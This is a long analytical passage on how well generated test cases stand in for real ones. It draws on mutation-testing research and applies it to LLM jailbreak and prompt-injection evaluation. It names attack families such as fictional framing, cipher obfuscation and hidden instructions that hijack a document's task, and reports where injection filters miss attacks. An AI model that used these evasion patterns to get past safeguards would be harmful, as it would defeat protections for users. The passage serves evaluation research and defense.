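Even if every rewritten prompt asks for harm and every recorded failure is genuine, a test can still use the wrong attacks. Each mutation operator makes one kind of change, so the choice of operators determines which kinds of attack appear in a test and how often. Operator bias is the error that results when the operators produce some kinds of fault or attack too often and others too rarely or never. Software engineers have collections of real bugs to compare their mutants with, so they can measure this bias better than testers of language models can.

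### Which operators imitate real bugs

*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (Gay and Salahirad, 2023) examined 144 real bugs from the five Java projects that Just and colleagues had studied. It applied 31 mutation operators to the lines that developers had changed to fix each bug, which gave 32,002 mutants. Just and colleagues had counted a bug as coupled if the test that exposed it also detected an extra mutant. Gay and Salahirad used a stricter criterion, calling a mutant strongly coupled to a bug only if it made exactly the same tests fail, with the same errors.

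Only 9.9% of the mutants met this standard, and 74 of the 144 bugs (51%) had at least one such mutant. The 51% may be too high, because the sample left out bugs in lines that no operator could change.

Each mutant also got a score from 0 (it did not compile) to 10 (strongly coupled). The scores varied widely between operators:

| What the operator does | Mutants | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
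| Swaps one shortcut assignment for another, such as "+=" for "/=" | 18 | 10 | 8.83 |
| Inserts a logical operator, such as "not" | 329 | 6 | 5.69 |
| Returns a different variable or function result | 3,706 | 6 | 5.21 |
| Does the same, but can also return fixed values found in the code | 18,679 | 3 | 3.97 |
| Changes a comparison or replaces a whole condition | 1,116 | 4 | 4.65 |
| Swaps an arithmetic operator, such as "+" for "*" | 396 | 2 | 3.98 |
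| Inserts the Java keyword "this" | 669 | 0 | 0.14 |

All 18 of the shortcut-assignment mutants came from one mathematics library, so their high score may not hold for other programs. The low score for arithmetic is more surprising, because programmers do make arithmetic mistakes. But many of the arithmetic mutants either went undetected or broke tests unrelated to the bug.

One operator, which replaces return statements, produced 58% of all the mutants. It made so many because a return statement usually has many possible replacements, not because programmers often return the wrong value. A mutation score based on all the mutants would therefore mostly measure how well the tests catch wrong return values.

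Gay and Salahirad suggest keeping only the operators with a median score of at least 4, which would remove 81% of the mutants. But they ranked the operators and tested the cutoff on the same 144 bugs, so the selection might work less well on other programs.

### Three tools, three scores

Most engineers use whatever operators their mutation tool provides. *Does Choice of Mutation Tool Matter?*, by Gopinath, Ahmed and colleagues, compares three tools on 25 Java projects, using the same tests for all three.

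| Project | Score with Judy | Score with Major | Score with Pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| java-api-wrapper | 15% | 85% | 76% |
| ognl | 14% | 6% | 56% |
| primitives | 93% | 71% | 36% |
| Average of all 25 projects | 55% | 56% | 59% |

The averages are close, so no tool is consistently stricter than the others. But on a single project, the choice of tool can make the same tests look excellent or terrible. Small samples explain some of this, since Judy made only 14 mutants for primitives, but not the 70-point gap for java-api-wrapper, where every tool made more than 600.

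To rule out equivalent mutants as the cause, Gopinath and colleagues discarded every mutant that no test detected and scored random halves of each project's tests. The differences between pairs of tools still had a standard deviation of 8 to 12 percentage points.

If prompt generators behave this way too, two of them could produce the same average attack success rate across many models but very different rates for one of those models. This matters because a developer usually wants to know about a single model.

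### The same operator in different programs

An operator can also be informative in one program and misleading in another. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, studied methods for deciding which tests to run first, which matters when running all of them takes hours. They scored each method by how early its ordering caught the faults. With n tests and m faults, where Tᵢ is the position of the first test that catches fault i,

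score = 1 − (T₁ + … + Tₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n).

If the third of ten tests catches the only fault, the score is 1 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.75.

Luo and colleagues scored eight methods on the 357 bugs from the 2014 study and on more than 35,000 mutants. The methods averaged 0.63 on the real bugs and 0.81 on the mutants. Removing trivial and redundant mutants lowered the average to 0.60, close to the average for real bugs, but the methods still ranked differently than they did on real bugs. The method that came last on real bugs came first on the mutants, both before and after the removal. Its last place is uncertain, because the differences between methods on real bugs were small enough to be due to chance.

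They then compared the rankings one operator at a time. A rank correlation of 1 means an operator's mutants put the eight methods in the same order as the real bugs did, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Program | Least representative operator | Most representative operator |
|---|---|---|
| Closure (a compiler) | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Math | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Chart | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| Time | −0.43 | 0.29 |
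| Lang | −0.79 | 0.14 |

The operator that deletes calls to functions with no return value did best in Closure and tied for worst in Chart. With only eight methods to rank, some of this variation must be noise, but Luo and colleagues found a plausible cause when they read the bug fixes. Closure depends heavily on conditions, and its developers often fixed bugs by changing a condition, as many standard operators do. Lang mostly handles text and lists, and its fixes more often involved complex changes, such as adding code to handle an error.

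Mutants can be representative enough to rank test methods well even when they imitate individual bugs poorly. They ranked test methods best on Closure, yet in the Gay and Salahirad study fewer than 1% of Closure's mutants were strongly coupled to a real bug. This was the lowest share of the five projects, because the compiler's internal checks caught many mutants and made unrelated tests fail.

### Mutants written by language models

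One response to operator bias is to replace the fixed rules with a language model guided by real bugs. Wang and colleagues search a collection of 130,000 real bugs for those in code most similar to the code being mutated, then give them to the model as examples. They compared this method with two earlier ones that also use language models, LLMut and LLMorpheus, on 1,991 other bugs.

| Measure of realism | New method | LLMut | LLMorpheus |
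|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-exposing tests that also detect at least one mutant | 92.6% | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Mutants that at least one bug-exposing test detects | 54.9% | 53.1% | 52.2% |
| Average similarity between the tests that fail on the mutant and on the bug | 38.4% | 25.6% | 10.2% |

The middle row, which Wang and colleagues call the coupling rate, hardly differs between the methods. The new method's large lead in the top row may come in large part from the number of mutants it produced. On the bugs from open-source projects, it produced 20,000 to 23,000 mutants with each openly available model, while LLMorpheus produced about 4,100. The coupling rate is also an average over two kinds of program with different results. With the new method, it was 37% to 43% for the open-source projects but 63% to 72% for short programs from coding contests.

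This definition of coupling is loose, since a mutant that breaks every test counts as coupled to every bug. By the same definition, about 50% of the rule-based mutants in the Gay and Salahirad study were coupled, or 63% of those that compiled. Those mutants had an advantage because they were all in lines that a fix had changed. But a coupling rate of 54.9% is not enough evidence that language models write more realistic faults than rules do.

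Other work does report an advantage over rules, though its size is unclear. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which mutants from GPT-4 improved the detection of real faults by nearly 30% over the best rule-based approach. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites a detection rate 1.8 times as high.

Kiele and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they asked five language models to plant one subtle fault in each correct solution to 542 small Python problems. A fault counted if the altered solution passed the problem's few basic tests but failed a much larger hidden set.

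| Source of the mutants | Success on 164 HumanEval problems | Success on 378 MBPP problems |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that could see the basic tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Language model that could not see them | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The language models did better than the rules even without seeing the tests, but seeing the tests made a much bigger difference. The experiment included no real bugs, so it shows that a model can find mistakes a set of tests misses but doesn't show that programmers would make them.

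*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares the two approaches on OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. The language model used the surrounding code to rewrite error handling, which a rule-based tool could do only if somebody had written an operator for it. Many of the bugs in Lang needed fixes of this sort. But the language model sometimes made several changes at once or replaced too much of the original code, and its faults were not automatically representative or reproducible. Operator bias is also harder to inspect in a language model, because an engineer can read a list of rules to see what is missing, while the patterns a model learned from its training data aren't written down.

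### Planted bugs in security testing

Security researchers have had a similar problem comparing fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by running programs on generated inputs. The comparison requires programs with known bugs, and many researchers have used LAVA, which plants security bugs automatically. Its best-known collection, LAVA-M, has a few dozen bugs in each of three programs and more than 2,000 in a fourth, so the total number of bugs a fuzzer finds mostly reflects its performance on the fourth program.

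*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warns that LAVA's synthetic bugs may not resemble natural ones. They follow a simple pattern, and fairly simple techniques can find all of them. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested this concern, and modern fuzzers commonly found LAVA's bugs but missed natural ones. Splitting a long comparison into short ones helped fuzzers find the synthetic bugs. A fuzzer that must guess a four-byte value all at once faces about 4.3 billion possibilities, but if it learns after each byte whether the guess was right, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. A fuzzer that does this could perform very well on synthetic bugs without being much better at finding natural ones that don't depend on such comparisons.

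Newer versions of LAVA plant harder bugs, but these still differ significantly from natural ones. LAVA's bugs erred by being easier to find than real ones, while Andrews and colleagues found that faults planted by hand were harder to catch. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no single correction can turn results on artificial faults into results on real ones.

### What people try

Nobody has a collection of real prompt attacks as good as the 357 Java bugs. The closest substitutes are conversations with ordinary users, competition entries, and attacks submitted by professional testers. Only the conversations took place outside a test, and even they don't show how many attackers caused harm.

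*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted tactics from users' attempts to get past language models' safeguards. The users' attacks contained a wider range of tactics than three existing sources of jailbreak templates. Some tactics, such as disguising a harmful request as humour, had not appeared in earlier lists. The users' attacks also combined more tactics per request, on average, than attacks from three automatic methods, including PAIR. Combining more tactics doesn't necessarily make an attack more successful, but it does make the attack less like the output of a rewriting rule that changes one thing at a time.

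*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the attacks from a red-teaming competition into seven families. Impersonation and fictional scenarios accounted for 696 conversations (51%). None of the seven operators that Moshood and colleagues used would turn a plain request into a fictional scenario. Their test would therefore include almost no examples of the most common human approach in the competition, unless the seed prompts already used it.

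Experts attack differently from the people in the competition. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, including people paid for finding weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the text with a cipher. In the competition, encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families, 9.4%. The researchers chose the 28 jailbreaks to cover a broad range of techniques, so the proportion with ciphers doesn't measure how often experts use them. Still, a generator modelled on either group would probably produce the wrong share of ciphers for the other, too few for these experts or too many for the competition.

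Games have produced the largest collections of human-written attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes an online game whose players wrote more than 126,000 attacks, with more structure and more combined tactics than automatically generated ones. But the players were trying to beat other players' defences, and may not have wanted the information a dangerous attacker would want.

In the competition, the most successful family of attacks worked 17.2% of the time and the least successful 9.4%, so any mix of the seven families would have had an overall success rate between those figures. Operator bias does little harm when all kinds of attack work about equally well. A wrong mix could have caused a larger error in the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, where role-play and template attacks succeeded almost twice as often as attacks overall.

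### Filters trained on synthetic attacks

A filter can learn only from the examples its developers give it, so one trained on generated attacks should do badly on the kinds that the generator left out. Many recent studies test this idea on prompt injection, where an attacker inserts instructions into text that a model reads.

Attention Tracker is a filter that measures how much of a model's attention goes to the user's instruction and how much to the rest of the text. It is based on the assumption that an injected instruction draws attention away from the user's. Its developers used examples written by GPT-4 to choose which parts of the model to watch, and reported that the choice also worked on other data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested that claim on four public test sets in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. They also built a variant that weighs all the attention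 measurements instead of averaging a selected few.

The table gives the area under the curve, which is the chance that a filter scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5. Each figure is an average over five language models.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, tuned on GPT-4's examples | Variant, trained on GPT-4's examples | Variant, trained on other examples from the same test set |
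|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (attacks on an email assistant) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (attacks in the output of tools) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (attacks in banking and workplace chat data) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The drop from 0.97 to 0.57 is weaker evidence against machine-written training data than it looks, because much of it has another cause. Attention Tracker still reached only 0.62 when Kawasaki and Lee tuned it on AgentDojo's own examples. In AgentDojo's long tool outputs, attacks often didn't shift attention in the direction the method relies on. The sample also had only 51 examples, and results for individual models ranged from 0.39 to 0.83.

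The variant gives a cleaner comparison because it could learn to recognise AgentDojo's attacks after training on similar ones. It scored about 0.32 lower when trained on GPT-4's examples than when trained on AgentDojo. But it also scored only 0.62 when trained on LLMail-Inject, whose attacks came from human competitors. Human authorship didn't help, so the important difference was probably the setting in which the attacks appeared.

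Most of the test sets are partly synthetic. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are benchmarks in which researchers planted attacks in tool outputs. People wrote the LLMail-Inject attacks, but they were targeting a simulated assistant, and Kawasaki and Lee had a language model create the harmless emails by removing the attacks. Only deepset may come from real use, according to Shire and Kim, and the filter tuned on GPT-4's examples did best on it. These results therefore show that a filter can fail when the kind of attack changes, but they don't show that training on synthetic data fails against real attackers.

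Shire and Kim trained filters on a collection in which GPT-4o-mini had reworded every harmless prompt and written about half of the attacks. A filter could reach an F1 score above 0.98 on held-out data of the same kind, but the same filter blocked about a third of the outside harmless prompts that discussed security or resembled instructions. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on prompts the team had written in a similar style, but many remained on the outside prompts.

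A change of subject could also make a filter less accurate. One of their filters caught only 43.5% of the attacks in text about computer code, although it caught nearly all attacks on other subjects. Another still caught attacks in legal text but wrongly blocked 25% of the harmless prompts there. Averaging the results over all subjects would have hidden both problems.

Fomin's experiment, which left out one collection of prompts at a time, helps explain such failures. A simple classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a filter could partly learn to recognise the sources of attacks instead of the attacks. Fomin classed 28% to 44% of the filters' most influential features as shortcuts of this kind. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap.

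Released filters have the same weakness. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three of them to give false alarms on about 1% of harmless prompts from one simple collection, then kept that setting while changing the test data. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The filters rated the missed attacks as safe with an average confidence of at least 99%, so a developer could not have found the errors by reviewing uncertain cases. All three did badly when a document contained a hidden instruction that hijacked the model's task but included nothing harmful, which fits the earlier evidence that safeguards react to alarming wording. Biswas made these documents by adding an instruction to the end of existing ones, and a real attacker might hide it more carefully.

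### Correcting a wrong mix

If testers know how often real attackers use each kind of attack, they can correct some of the bias with arithmetic. Here is an invented example with three kinds:

| Kind of attack | Success rate | Share of generated attacks | Share of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 30% |

The attack success rate in the test is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. Real attackers succeed 0.3 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 16.6% of the time, almost four times as often.

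To reweight the results, the tester multiplies the success rate of each kind by its real share instead of its generated share. This works for A and B, which together contribute 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 percentage points to the real rate. It can't work for C, because the generator made no attacks of that kind, so there is no success rate to multiply. The test data are therefore compatible with any real rate from 4.6%, if C never succeeds, to 34.6%, if it always does.

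Leaving C out and scaling up the other two to replace it would give 4.6% / 0.7, or about 6.6%. This is right only if C succeeds about as often as the average of A and B. Generating another million attacks of kinds A and B would not narrow the range, because its width, 30 points, is the share of real attacks that the test leaves out.

Testing even a small sample of kind C attacks narrows the estimate of the total considerably. If 40 out of 100 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for C is about 30% to 50%, which puts the total between roughly 14% and 20%. For the same reason, software engineers would learn more from a few dozen bugs that no obvious operator can represent (about one in six bugs in the 2014 study) than from thousands more mutants with swapped comparison signs.

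The real share of each kind is also uncertain, but a tester who has measured all three can at least calculate the result for several plausible mixes and report the range.

Reweighting also assumes that a generated attack of kind A succeeds as often as a real one of kind A, and that every attack belongs to only one kind. The users studied in *WildTeaming at Scale* often combined tactics. An attack that combines A and B might succeed far more often than either alone, and testers can't calculate any such increase by reweighting the separate success rates. They would have to treat each common combination as its own kind and generate examples of it.

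## Does catching more mutants go with catching more real faults?

A mutation score can be useful even if most mutants look nothing like real bugs. An engineer comparing two test suites (sets of tests for the same program) mainly needs to know whether the one that detects more mutants also tends to detect more real bugs. Software researchers have disagreed about this for well over a decade, largely because of the number of tests in each suite. Testers of language models face a similar problem, because an attack success rate depends on the number of attempts.

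### Bigger test suites catch more of everything

Suppose each test in a large collection has a 2% chance of detecting any given mutant and, independently, a 2% chance of detecting a real bug. A suite of 10 tests will detect about 18% of the mutants and has about an 18% chance of detecting the bug. For a suite of 100 tests, both figures are about 87%. Mutation scores and bug detection would therefore rise together as suites got larger, even though a test that detects a mutant is no more likely than any other test to detect the bug.

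*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) raised this problem for coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five large Java programs, 1,000 for each program and size. They used Kendall's tau to measure the correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected. Ignoring ties, tau is the chance that, of two suites picked at random, the one with higher coverage detects more mutants, minus the chance that it detects fewer. For the program Joda Time, tau was at least 0.80 across suites of all sizes, but fell to about zero among suites of the same size. For Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size and the kind of coverage.

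Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to measure how good a test suite was, and suggested that the mutation score might be a better guide than coverage. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) tested the mutation score in a similar way, but with real bugs. They used 68 bugs from four C programs and 231 of the 357 Java bugs from the 2014 study by Just and colleagues, leaving out the Java bugs that took too long to run. For each bug, they combined the developers' tests with many automatically generated ones.

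They drew 10,000 suites of random sizes from each pool, each containing up to 20% of the tests. They then drew another 10,000 suites at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool. For every suite, they recorded the mutation score and whether any test detected the bug. They calculated Kendall's tau and the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

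When the suites varied in size, most of the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. At a fixed size they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20, in both C and Java. A Pearson correlation of 0.20 means that a straight-line relationship with one quantity accounts for only 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in the other.

In a separate analysis, Papadakis and colleagues found that a suite's size and mutation score each helped predict whether it would detect the bug, and that the two together predicted it better than either alone. But they warned against using mutants in place of real bugs in experiments, which is what most researchers use mutants for.

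### How weak correlations can go with useful guidance

More encouragingly, Papadakis and colleagues found in the same study that the suites with the highest mutation scores were more likely to detect the bug than suites of the same size overall. For the top tenth at each size, the gain averaged 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs. For the top quarter, the gains were 8 and 18 points. These averages appear to cover only the bugs with a statistically significant gain. There was no significant gain for 40% of the Java bugs and 13% of the C bugs.

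A correlation can be weak despite these gains because it describes the whole range of scores, while the gains concern only the top. Suppose half of all suites of a given size detect a bug, but 61% of the top tenth do, and the score makes no difference within the top tenth or among the other suites. The correlation between score and detection then cannot exceed 0.07, yet getting a suite into the top tenth raises its chance of catching the bug 11 percentage points above the average for all suites.

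Another part of the explanation is that most mutants are irrelevant to the real bug. Papadakis and colleagues measured how closely each mutant's behavior matched the bug's, using the formula described earlier for security flaws, which gives 1 if exactly the same tests fail on both. For about half of the bugs, the closest mutant had a similarity of at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. Because the mutation score gives every mutant the same weight, it mostly measures how well a suite detects faults that have little to do with the bug.

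Suppose a program has 100 mutants, one of which fails exactly the same tests as a real bug. One test suite detects 80 mutants, including that one. Another suite of the same size detects 85, but not that one, so it scores higher but misses the bug. A developer who keeps adding tests until the suite detects all 100 will still catch the bug. The list of undetected mutants therefore helps this developer, even though the scores would mislead someone choosing between the two suites.

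### The case against fixing the size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, objected to comparing random suites of equal size. They weren't neutral, since members of the team, including Holmes and Just, had co-written three of the four conflicting studies they set out to reconcile. Papadakis and colleagues wrote the fourth and shared their data.

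Their main objection is that developers don't usually choose the size of a test suite first. In the example of tests with a 2% chance of success, somebody did, and the other two numbers followed from that choice. Size is therefore a confounder in the example, meaning that it influences two other things and so makes them look connected. Developers usually write a test because they have added a feature, found a bug or noticed a gap, and the suite grows as a result.

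Suppose a developer sees an undetected mutant, writes a test for it and catches a real bug with that test. The mutation score, the size of the suite and the number of bugs caught all go up because the developer responded to the mutant. We can see this benefit by comparing the suite before and after the new test, but a comparison of equal-sized suites excludes that pair. Chen and colleagues point out that the correlation could drop at fixed size either because size is a confounder or because mutants lead developers to add useful tests, so the drop cannot establish that size is a confounder.

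The number of tests is also a somewhat arbitrary measure, because a developer can put the same ten checks into one test or spread them over ten. Chen and colleagues note that the developers in the 2014 study were as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one when they exposed a bug.

### A ceiling on the correlation

There is also a statistical problem, because a suite either detects a bug or doesn't. The Pearson correlation between a yes-or-no result and a score that follows a bell curve can never reach 1. If a share p of the suites detect the bug, the highest possible correlation is

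r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p. The ceiling is 0.80 if half of the suites detect the bug, 0.58 if 90% do, and 0.27 if 99% do.

Large random suites often detect a bug almost every time. For one bug in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect it. A suite with 10% of the pool misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%, so about 91% of such suites detect the bug. The correlation then cannot exceed 0.56, however good a guide the mutation score is. Chen and colleagues report the following correlations for this bug and three others:

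| Bug | Tests in the pool that detect it | Mixed sizes | 5% of pool | 10% of pool | 15% of pool | 20% of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 (42%) | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Math-6 | 152 (2.0%) | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Closure-100 | 23 (0.38%) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Lang-51 | 1 (0.01%) | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Almost every fixed-size suite detected Chart-24 and Math-6, which left almost no variation in detection for the mutation score to explain. Chen and colleagues recorded the correlation as 0 when every suite detected the bug. Lang-51 fits worst with the view that suite size explains the correlation, because fixing the size made the correlation stronger.

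For Closure-100, the correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.12 as the suites get larger, but the formula's ceiling also falls, from about 0.76 to 0.22. The correlation stays between 55% and 59% of its ceiling at all four sizes, so the decline is mostly due to the falling ceiling. With mixed sizes, the correlation is 0.70, against a ceiling of about 0.71. Fixing the size therefore does seem to weaken the relationship for this bug, but by much less than the drop from 0.70 to 0.12 suggests. These ratios are rough because the scores may not follow a bell curve, and Chen and colleagues caution that dividing by the ceiling has no statistical guarantee.

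Given their objections, the low correlations don't show whether mutants are good or poor substitutes for real bugs. Chen and colleagues reanalysed only the Java bugs, so Papadakis and colleagues' results for C still stand.

### Choosing tests by mutants, by coverage or at random

To account for size more realistically, Chen and colleagues simulated a developer who selects tests to meet a goal. For each of the same 231 Java bugs, they went through only the developer-written tests, in random order, and kept a test only if it detected a mutant that the tests already selected had missed. They stopped when the selected tests detected every mutant that the full set could detect. They did the same with coverage, keeping a test only if it ran new code. They repeated each selection 100 times per bug and, at every step, compared the selected tests with the same number of randomly chosen ones.

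Selecting tests by mutants and selecting them by coverage both beat random selection. The random suites were just as large, so mutants do more than make people write more tests. Coverage did at least as well as mutants while there was still new code to run, and mutants became more useful after that. Choosing tests by coverage first and then by mutants worked best at every suite size. Chen and colleagues compare this method to Google's practice.

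They also examined how often test suites that catch a bug still catch it after being trimmed. Most did if they still detected all the same mutants. Suites trimmed to keep only their coverage lost much of their ability to catch the bug, though they were also smaller.

Papadakis and colleagues had also found that high-scoring suites beat random ones of the same size. The two teams agree that mutants can help developers improve their tests, but disagree about whether low correlations are a reason not to use mutation scores in experiments.

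### Probabilistic coupling

Because simulations like these take a lot of computing, Chen and colleagues proposed a quicker measure called probabilistic coupling. For a particular mutant and a particular real bug, it is

P(a test detects the bug, given that it detects the mutant).

An engineer can estimate probabilistic coupling by dividing the number of tests that detect both the mutant and the real fault by the number that detect the mutant. In the earlier example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) both expose the mutant with the reversed comparison. Only (1, 2) exposes the bug that always returns b, so the probabilistic coupling is 1/2. A developer who picked one of these two tests at random to catch the mutant would have an even chance of catching the bug.

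If the function that always returns b is the mutant and the reversed comparison is the bug, the result is 1, because the only test that detects the mutant also detects the bug. The similarity formula gives 0.71 whichever of the two is the mutant. Probabilistic coupling is closer to what a developer wants to know, since the developer has the mutant and hopes a test for it will catch an unknown bug. The 2014 study worked in the opposite direction, starting from tests that caught known bugs.

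For each bug, Chen and colleagues use the highest value of any mutant, so that the many mutants in unrelated code don't lower the result. Across the 231 bugs, these values were close to the detection rates in the simulations. But the highest of many values can be high by luck. If only one test in the suite detects a mutant, and that test also catches the bug, the coupling is 1. A tool that makes more mutants has more chances to produce such a match.

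Other researchers have since adapted the idea. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) uses probabilistic coupling to locate a fault, assuming that strongly coupled mutants tend to be near it. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* uses a similar measure for neural networks, with a probability of detection for each input instead of a yes or no.

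### Replications with tests written by language models

The argument about test suite size has continued. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) calls the mutation score a contested proxy and cites Papadakis and colleagues' results as a reason for caution. It also reports how many mutants each suite detected per test, because one of its comparisons is between a suite of 4 tests and a suite of 81.

The largest recent replication, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), reached a different conclusion. It used 11 language models to write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a bug. Two models ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 13 sources of tests. For the main analysis, the models saw the corrected code. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one test passed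 on the corrected method and failed on the buggy one.

Zhao and colleagues found only weak correlations between mutation scores and bug detection among tests from the same source. But across the 13 sources, the correlation between each source's average mutation score and its bug detection rate was 0.86. When they cut every suite to 3, 5 or 10 tests, the correlation was still 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, respectively.

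They suggest that size mattered less than in the earlier work because of how the suites were created. The models typically wrote around ten tests for a single method, and a longer suite may only mean that the method had more behaviour to check. In the 2018 experiment, the suites were random samples from a pool of tests, so each additional test was another chance to detect both mutants and bugs. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) also found no advantage in size by itself. Suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.31, though the study compared suites for different programs.

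With only thirteen points, the correlations are imprecise. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.60 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.86, and about 0.2 to 0.9 for the lower of the two values near 0.70. The correlations also depend on which mutants the score counts. When Zhao and colleagues counted only mutants in code that a suite ran, the correlation across sources dropped to 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant.

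The result also applies only to tests that guard working code against future mistakes. If a model writes tests for code that already has a bug, the tests may require the wrong behaviour. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a text comparison wrongly reported two equal pieces of text as different, and a model wrote a test requiring that result. Mutation testing can't help here, because it begins by discarding tests that fail on the existing code, including any that expose the bug.

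Mutation scores may therefore correctly rank very different sources of tests but not show which of two similar suites is better. If the same is true of prompts, results on mutated prompts could separate a well-protected model from a poorly protected one without correctly ranking two versions of the same model.

### The number of attempts

For prompts, the number of attempts corresponds to suite size. An attack with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 92% chance in 50.

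The objection to fixing the size of test suites is weaker here. Testers normally choose the number of attempts in advance, much as Papadakis and colleagues chose their suite sizes, so it makes sense to give two attack methods or two models the same number. But real attackers are more like software developers, who stop when they have what they want or lose patience, so no single number of attempts can represent all attackers.

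Testing models with the same number of attempts can still hide a difference between them. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on one model and 5% on another. With one attempt per request, the measured rates differ by 3 percentage points. The rates are 64% and 92% with 50 attempts, but 98% and nearly 100% with 200. At that point we can hardly tell the models apart, just as we can't tell random test suites apart using a bug that they all detect.

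### Some requests are harder than others

The calculation for 5% assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Here are three ways to get an average of 5% on the first attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% for one request in 20, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

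A tester who has made only one attempt per request cannot tell which row applies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to solve this by making a moderate number of attempts at each request and estimating how the chances of success vary. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a share S(n) of the requests has succeeded at least once within n attempts, they predict that after a larger number N the share will be

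S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from fitting the curve. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so further attempts add little. If 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, then going to 1,000 attempts halves the remaining 40%, because 0.1^0.3 is about 0.5. The predicted success rate is 80%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the better of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple alterations to the text did worse than a rival on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

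The fitted curve describes one attack, model, judge and set of requests, so testers have to refit it if any of these changes. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

### How attempts change a benchmark's conclusions

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much these choices can matter. The study tested eight attack methods on three small, openly available models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. Three automatic judges scored the answers: one that only looked for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT scoring instructions.

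One experiment compared two attacks on the model Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge. One, DeepInception, places a request inside a science-fiction story, while the other repeatedly rewords the request.

| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one answer for DeepInception, up to 25 for rewording | 32% | 64% |
| Changed: up to five answers for each | 66% | 16% |

Rewording was ahead by 32 points in the original comparison and behind by 50 in the changed one. The comparisons differed in the number of searches as well as the number of answers. The original rewording attack ran five separate searches, while the changed version ran only one, which can get stuck with a poor starting point. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

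The figures for DeepInception fit the point that some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If every request had a 32% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would have succeeded for about 85% of requests, well above the observed 66%.

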